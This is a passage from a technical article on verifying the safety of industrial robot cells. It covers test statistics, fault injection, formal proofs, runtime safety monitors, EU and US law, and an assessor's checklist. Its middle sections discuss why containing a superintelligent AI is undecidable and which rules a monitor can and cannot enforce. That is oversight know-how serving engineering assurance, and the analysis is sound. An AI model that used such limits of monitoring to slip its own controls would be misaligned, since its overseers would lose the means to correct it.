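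Testers can save time by counting uses instead of hours. The worker's hands come near the arm 30 times an hour, so 3 million hours contain 90 million approaches. A rig that triggered a stop every ten seconds would need about 28 years to reproduce them and would wear out many brakes. The test must also resemble real use. Triggering 90 million stops with a steel rod at floor level does not test whether the robot stops for a worker who leans over the scanner's field.

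Very small programs are the exception mentioned earlier, because engineers can test every input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could test all 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no inputs in about four hours. Adding a fourth 8-bit number would raise the time to 39 days.

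### What fault injection, parts data and simulation add

In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose and check that the robot still stops. They might cut one of a sensor's two wires, bridge a contactor so it behaves as if welded shut, or freeze the program that sends messages to the watchdog. The Siemens engineers did this when they interrupted the wireless link to their humanoid. An afternoon of fault injection can reveal a mistake that might otherwise stay hidden until a part failed in service.

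Fault injection can also support a figure for diagnostic coverage. If the controller detects all of 300 injected faults, engineers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of such faults. This figure applies to the factory only if the 300 are a representative sample of the faults that will occur there. Engineers tend to choose faults that are easy to cause, such as a cut wire, but a corroded connector that fails in damp weather may behave differently.

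Engineers can use data on parts to calculate failure rates that nobody could measure on one robot. If a maker finds that 10% of its contactors have failed dangerously after a million operations, ISO's method gives an average of ten million operations per dangerous failure. At 30 stops an hour, one contactor would fail dangerously about three times in a million hours, which is too often for it to meet PL d on its own.

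The result depends on how people use the cell. If a layout change causes the light beam to stop the arm 60 times an hour, the contactor's failure rate doubles, even if the safety controller is unchanged. The calculation also assumes that the factory uses the contactor within its rated load and replaces it on time.

Simulation can cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test with people. A hundred computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, could simulate 3 million hours in less than two weeks. But the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated robot, people and sensors. Some real robot arms hit harder than the contact formula for a trapped hand predicted, and a simulation built on that formula would contain the same error however long it ran. Engineers should therefore use simulation to find the worst cases and then measure some of those on the real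 machine.

Together, these methods work well for a simple safety function. Parts data covers the hardware, fault injection covers the diagnostic checks, exhaustive tests cover a short program, and a stopping test covers the brakes. They don't give a failure rate for a humanoid's balancing software, so anyone claiming PL d for it would still need close to the 3 million hours of testing.

### Why no program can check every other program

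A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. But a factory cannot have the ideal checking program, one that could read any robot program and report whether it would ever harm someone. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved this in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), where they call the checker's task the "harming problem".

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program, someone could write a robot program that first runs it with the arm switched off and then swings the arm into the worker. The robot program would harm the worker if, and only if, the inner program finished, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program finishes. Since no procedure can do that,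 no perfect harm checker exists. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

For example, a robot program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and swing the arm when it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that there isn't one, so nobody knows whether this program is dangerous.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could compute how to contain a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than people. Their result matters much less in a factory because, as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out, it applies only to arbitrary programs, and an integrator doesn't have to accept those. The integrator can limit the safety controller to programs that have no open-ended loops and so always finish. The integrator can also use a checker that may answer "don't know", and reject every program that gets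 this answer. This will exclude some harmless programs, which somebody then has to rewrite in a simpler form.

Some individual programs can be analyzed even when the general problem is undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They mention about 40 five-state programs for which nobody had been able to prove whether they ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

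Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that it can't help with a superintelligence, which needs unrestricted programs and takes in the state of the whole world. The neural networks in today's robots fall between these cases. They are hard to verify because they may have billions of weights and because nobody has a mathematical definition of which camera images contain a hand. Turing's result is not the obstacle, since one pass through such a network is a fixed calculation that always finishes.

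### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A safety controller avoids the harming problem because it doesn't have to predict what the production software will do. It checks one step at a time and stops the arm if the next step would break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The paper is about computer security, but Schneider sees no obstacle to using the same mechanisms in safety-critical systems.

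The monitor has a record of the steps so far and no information about the future. A rule is enforceable only if:

- each run of the program either follows the rule or breaks it, whatever other runs might have done
- nothing that happens later can make up for breaking it
- every violation shows after a finite time.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property, whether or not it has anything to do with injury.

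"Never move faster than 250 mm/s while a person is within one metre" is a safety property. If the log shows the arm moving at 400 mm/s with somebody 80 cm away, the arm broke the rule at that moment, and slowing down afterwards doesn't change that. But a log can never prove that the robot broke the rule "Eventually rescue the trapped person", because however long the robot has done nothing, it could still carry out the rescue later. The monitor therefore never has a reason to intervene. The "through inaction" half of Asimov's First Law has the same problem.

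Adding a deadline to a rule makes violations detectable, but a monitor may still be unable to prevent them. "Release a trapped hand within two seconds" is a safety property because a violation shows after two seconds. However, as Schneider notes for a similar rule, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time. If the hand is still trapped after 1.9 seconds, halting the software leaves it trapped past the deadline.

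*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In the paper's examples, a monitor can block logins for three units of time after a failure, but it can't ensure that every request gets a delivery within three units. Similarly, the safety controller in the gearbox cell can prevent a restart for three seconds after a scanner fault, but it can't guarantee that the gripper will open within three seconds of trapping a hand. A requirement to act, such as opening the gripper, therefore has to be met through the design of the machine.

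The safety controller also cannot control where people walk, only observe it. If somebody steps inside the one-metre line while the arm is moving at 1 m/s, the arm breaks the speed rule before the controller can react. The integrator therefore needs a stricter rule that limits commands so that the arm can always slow down before a person walking at 1.6 m/s could cross the line. The separation formula sets much the same requirement for an arm that has to stop.

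An integrator can check Schneider's conditions for a working monitor. The monitor must receive every relevant step, so the integrator has to list every route by which a command can reach the motors, including the teach pendant and the remote service connection. The production software must also be unable to change the monitor's program or settings.

Several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. A stricter rule also enforces every weaker one. In the extreme case, a controller that never lets the arm move enforces every safety property about the arm's movement. An assessor should therefore ask whether the cell can still do its job.

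### A proof about a welding cell

In formal verification, engineers describe a system mathematically, and a computer checks whether a property holds in every situation the description allows. *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes a method that expresses the behaviour of the robot and the person in a robot cell as formulas about time. A program called Zot looks for a sequence of events that satisfies the formulas. If engineers ask for a sequence that ends in a hazard, Zot returns either an example or "unsatisfiable". The researchers wanted to show the examples in a 3D simulator so an assessor could watch how the hazard arises.

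In *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) had the computer select the safety controller as well. They studied a cell at a British company in which an operator puts parts on a shared bench and a robot arm carries them to a spot welder and back. A light barrier covers the bench and a laser range finder covers the floor. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) reports that both sensors in the existing cell simply triggered an emergency stop.

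The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the cell, the actions available in each state and the probability of each outcome. A state includes what the arm and the welder are doing, which safety mode is active and which of four areas the operator is in. An early version of the model covered seven hazards and accidents and had about 21,700 states, and selecting a controller took less than a minute.

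The researchers wrote the requirements as formulas that the computer could check. These included:

- The controller detects each hazard within a set number of steps.
- It brings the hazard under control with at least a set probability.
- The cell can then resume and finish the job.
- The cell never gets stuck partway through a cycle.
- The probability of avoiding an accident stays above a set limit.

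In a version with three hazards, the average probability of avoiding an accident rose from 87% without the safety controller to 97% with it. From the most dangerous starting state, the probability was 63% with or without the controller.

These percentages are useful for comparing controllers, but they are not failure rates, and nobody could derive a performance level from them. The average gives every starting state the same weight, whether it occurs every minute or once a year. The researchers also write that they relied more on the relative risk of activities than on accurate numbers. Taken literally, a 3% chance of an accident would mean about seven accidents in 240 hazardous situations.

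The researchers also compared several ways of responding to a hazard, using their own units for productivity and risk.

| Response | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop for every hazard | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force at the bench, full stop if someone enters the cell | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit force at the bench, adjust speed to distance if someone enters the cell | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

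The second option looks the most attractive. Compared with a full stop, it gains about half as much productivity as the third option, with less than a seventh of the risk.

Gleirscher and colleagues then turned a selected controller into working code and tested it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. In 100 runs, they varied how long the operator waited at four points on the way to the bench and the welder. Every run met the requirements, which by the earlier calculation still allows a failure rate of up to 3% per run. But the researchers mainly wanted to cover every kind of interruption during every activity of the robot and the welder, and they did.

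The researchers also tested a case that the model didn't include, in which one operator reached across the bench while another walked up to the welder. The controller responded correctly to the person at the bench, but it didn't warn the person at the welder, and the welder stayed on. The proof was still valid for the model, which contained only one operator, who had to leave the bench before entering the cell. The researchers left out the second operator to keep the example simple and write that a fuller risk assessment would normally include one. In the gearbox cell, the second person could be a cleaner or a trainee. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard now covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a second person walking in seems easy to foresee.

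The model also relied on the sensors to identify the operator's area correctly, and it measured distance only in terms of those four areas. The researchers didn't test the controller on the physical cell, partly because Covid-19 restrictions kept them out of the laboratory. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, argues that this kind of analysis needs a reasonably realistic model of human behaviour. An integrator who relies on a proof should therefore list its assumptions, such as "only one person enters at a time", and either check each one on the factory floor or enforce it, for example with a gate that admits one person.

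### European law

Following a standard is voluntary, but it can make legal approval much easier. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025, the European edition of the robot standard, in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, under Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015. A copyright dispute that followed a ruling by the European Court of Justice had made the listing uncertain.

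The standard is now harmonised under the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. If a maker applies it, authorities presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This presumption of conformity doesn't extend to hazards outside the standard, such as a humanoid robot falling over.

Usually no authority inspects a robot cell before it goes into use. The robot's maker supplies a declaration of the requirements the arm meets. The integrator assesses the finished cell, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

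The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. The September listing was made under the directive, so anyone who supplies a robot once the regulation applies should check whether the Official Journal also lists the standard under it.

Under the regulation, a person or firm that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale, including to its software, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine the change affects. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. A heavier gripper might not qualify if it needs only a longer separation distance, but it probably would if it needs an extra light curtain and changes to the safety controller to accommodate it.

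Under the regulation, makers can't rely on their own assessment of safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for this work, must take part, for example by examining the design or the maker's quality system. The same requirement covers machines with such systems built in, but it applies only to the system and not to the rest of the machine.

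It's unclear how this applies to a camera that detects people with a network whose weights stay fixed after sale. Its maker could argue that a fixed network doesn't evolve. Since such a network's failure rate is so hard to establish, it would be safer to ask a notified body before designing a cell around the camera.

The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Data on its safety-related decisions must remain available for a year after recording. In practice, a robot that learns new movements at work will need fixed limits on those movements, which a conventional safety controller can provide.

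The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk AI, a category that can include safety components. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Machinery Regulation's requirements still apply from January 2027. Because the two laws overlap, the maker of an AI safety component has to read the amended texts together before choosing an approval procedure.

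### American law

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for robot cells, and most of the legal duty falls on the employer. OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An inspector can cite a published robot standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, even though the standard isn't binding.

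OSHA's general rules also apply. Its machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires protection from hazards such as moving parts. Its rule on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires employers to write lockout procedures for servicing, train the people who use them and inspect the procedures at least once a year. The hazardous energy rule exempts minor, routine adjustments during production if other measures protect people effectively. A factory could use this exemption for clearing jams, but only if the arm can't start while somebody is reaching in.

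An American factory should ask its integrator for the same evidence that a European factory needs. Otherwise, it may find out only after an accident that nobody measured the robot's stopping time.

### An assessor's checklist

Hartmann and colleagues describe Annex G, a new annex to the standard, as a table for checking a robot or application against each design requirement. The shorter list below covers the gearbox cell. If evidence for an item is missing, the assessor should keep people away from the moving arm until somebody supplies it.

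| Item | Evidence to ask for | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | A task list that includes jams, cleaning, servicing and a second person, checked by the people who do the work | A list copied from a similar cell |
| Safety functions | The trigger, reaction, safe state and performance level of each function, linked to a hazard | "PL d" for the robot as a whole |
| Failure rates | A calculation with the makers' data, the number of stops per hour and replacement dates | A certificate for one component |
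| Fault detection | A record of each injected fault and how the cell responded | A circuit diagram with two channels |
| Stopping | Measured time and distance at full speed, with the heaviest load and the arm stretched out | The robot's data sheet |
| Contact | Force and pressure measurements for each likely contact point | A calculated speed limit |
| Safety program | An independent review, plus tests of every input combination or a formal proof | Months of production without an accident |
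| Proofs and simulations | A list of assumptions, with a check of each one in the real cell | A report that the model passed |
| Independence | Attempts to break a limit from the task program, the pendant and the remote connection | A statement that the systems are separate |
| Servicing | A trial of the lockout procedure, the enabling switch and the restart, carried out by a technician | A written procedure that nobody has tried |
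| Settings | The current checksum, the approved values and the name of the person who approved them | A checksum with no approved record |
| Learned models | A test showing that the model can't cancel a stop or, if it performs a safety function, a measured failure rate and any certificate the law requires | A high benchmark score |
| Later changes | Results of new tests after each change of tool, part, layout or software | A note that the cell still works |
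| European approval | The technical file, the signed declaration and the current listing of each standard used | A CE mark on the robot arm |
| American duties | A guarding assessment, lockout procedures, training records and yearly inspection records | The robot maker's declaration |
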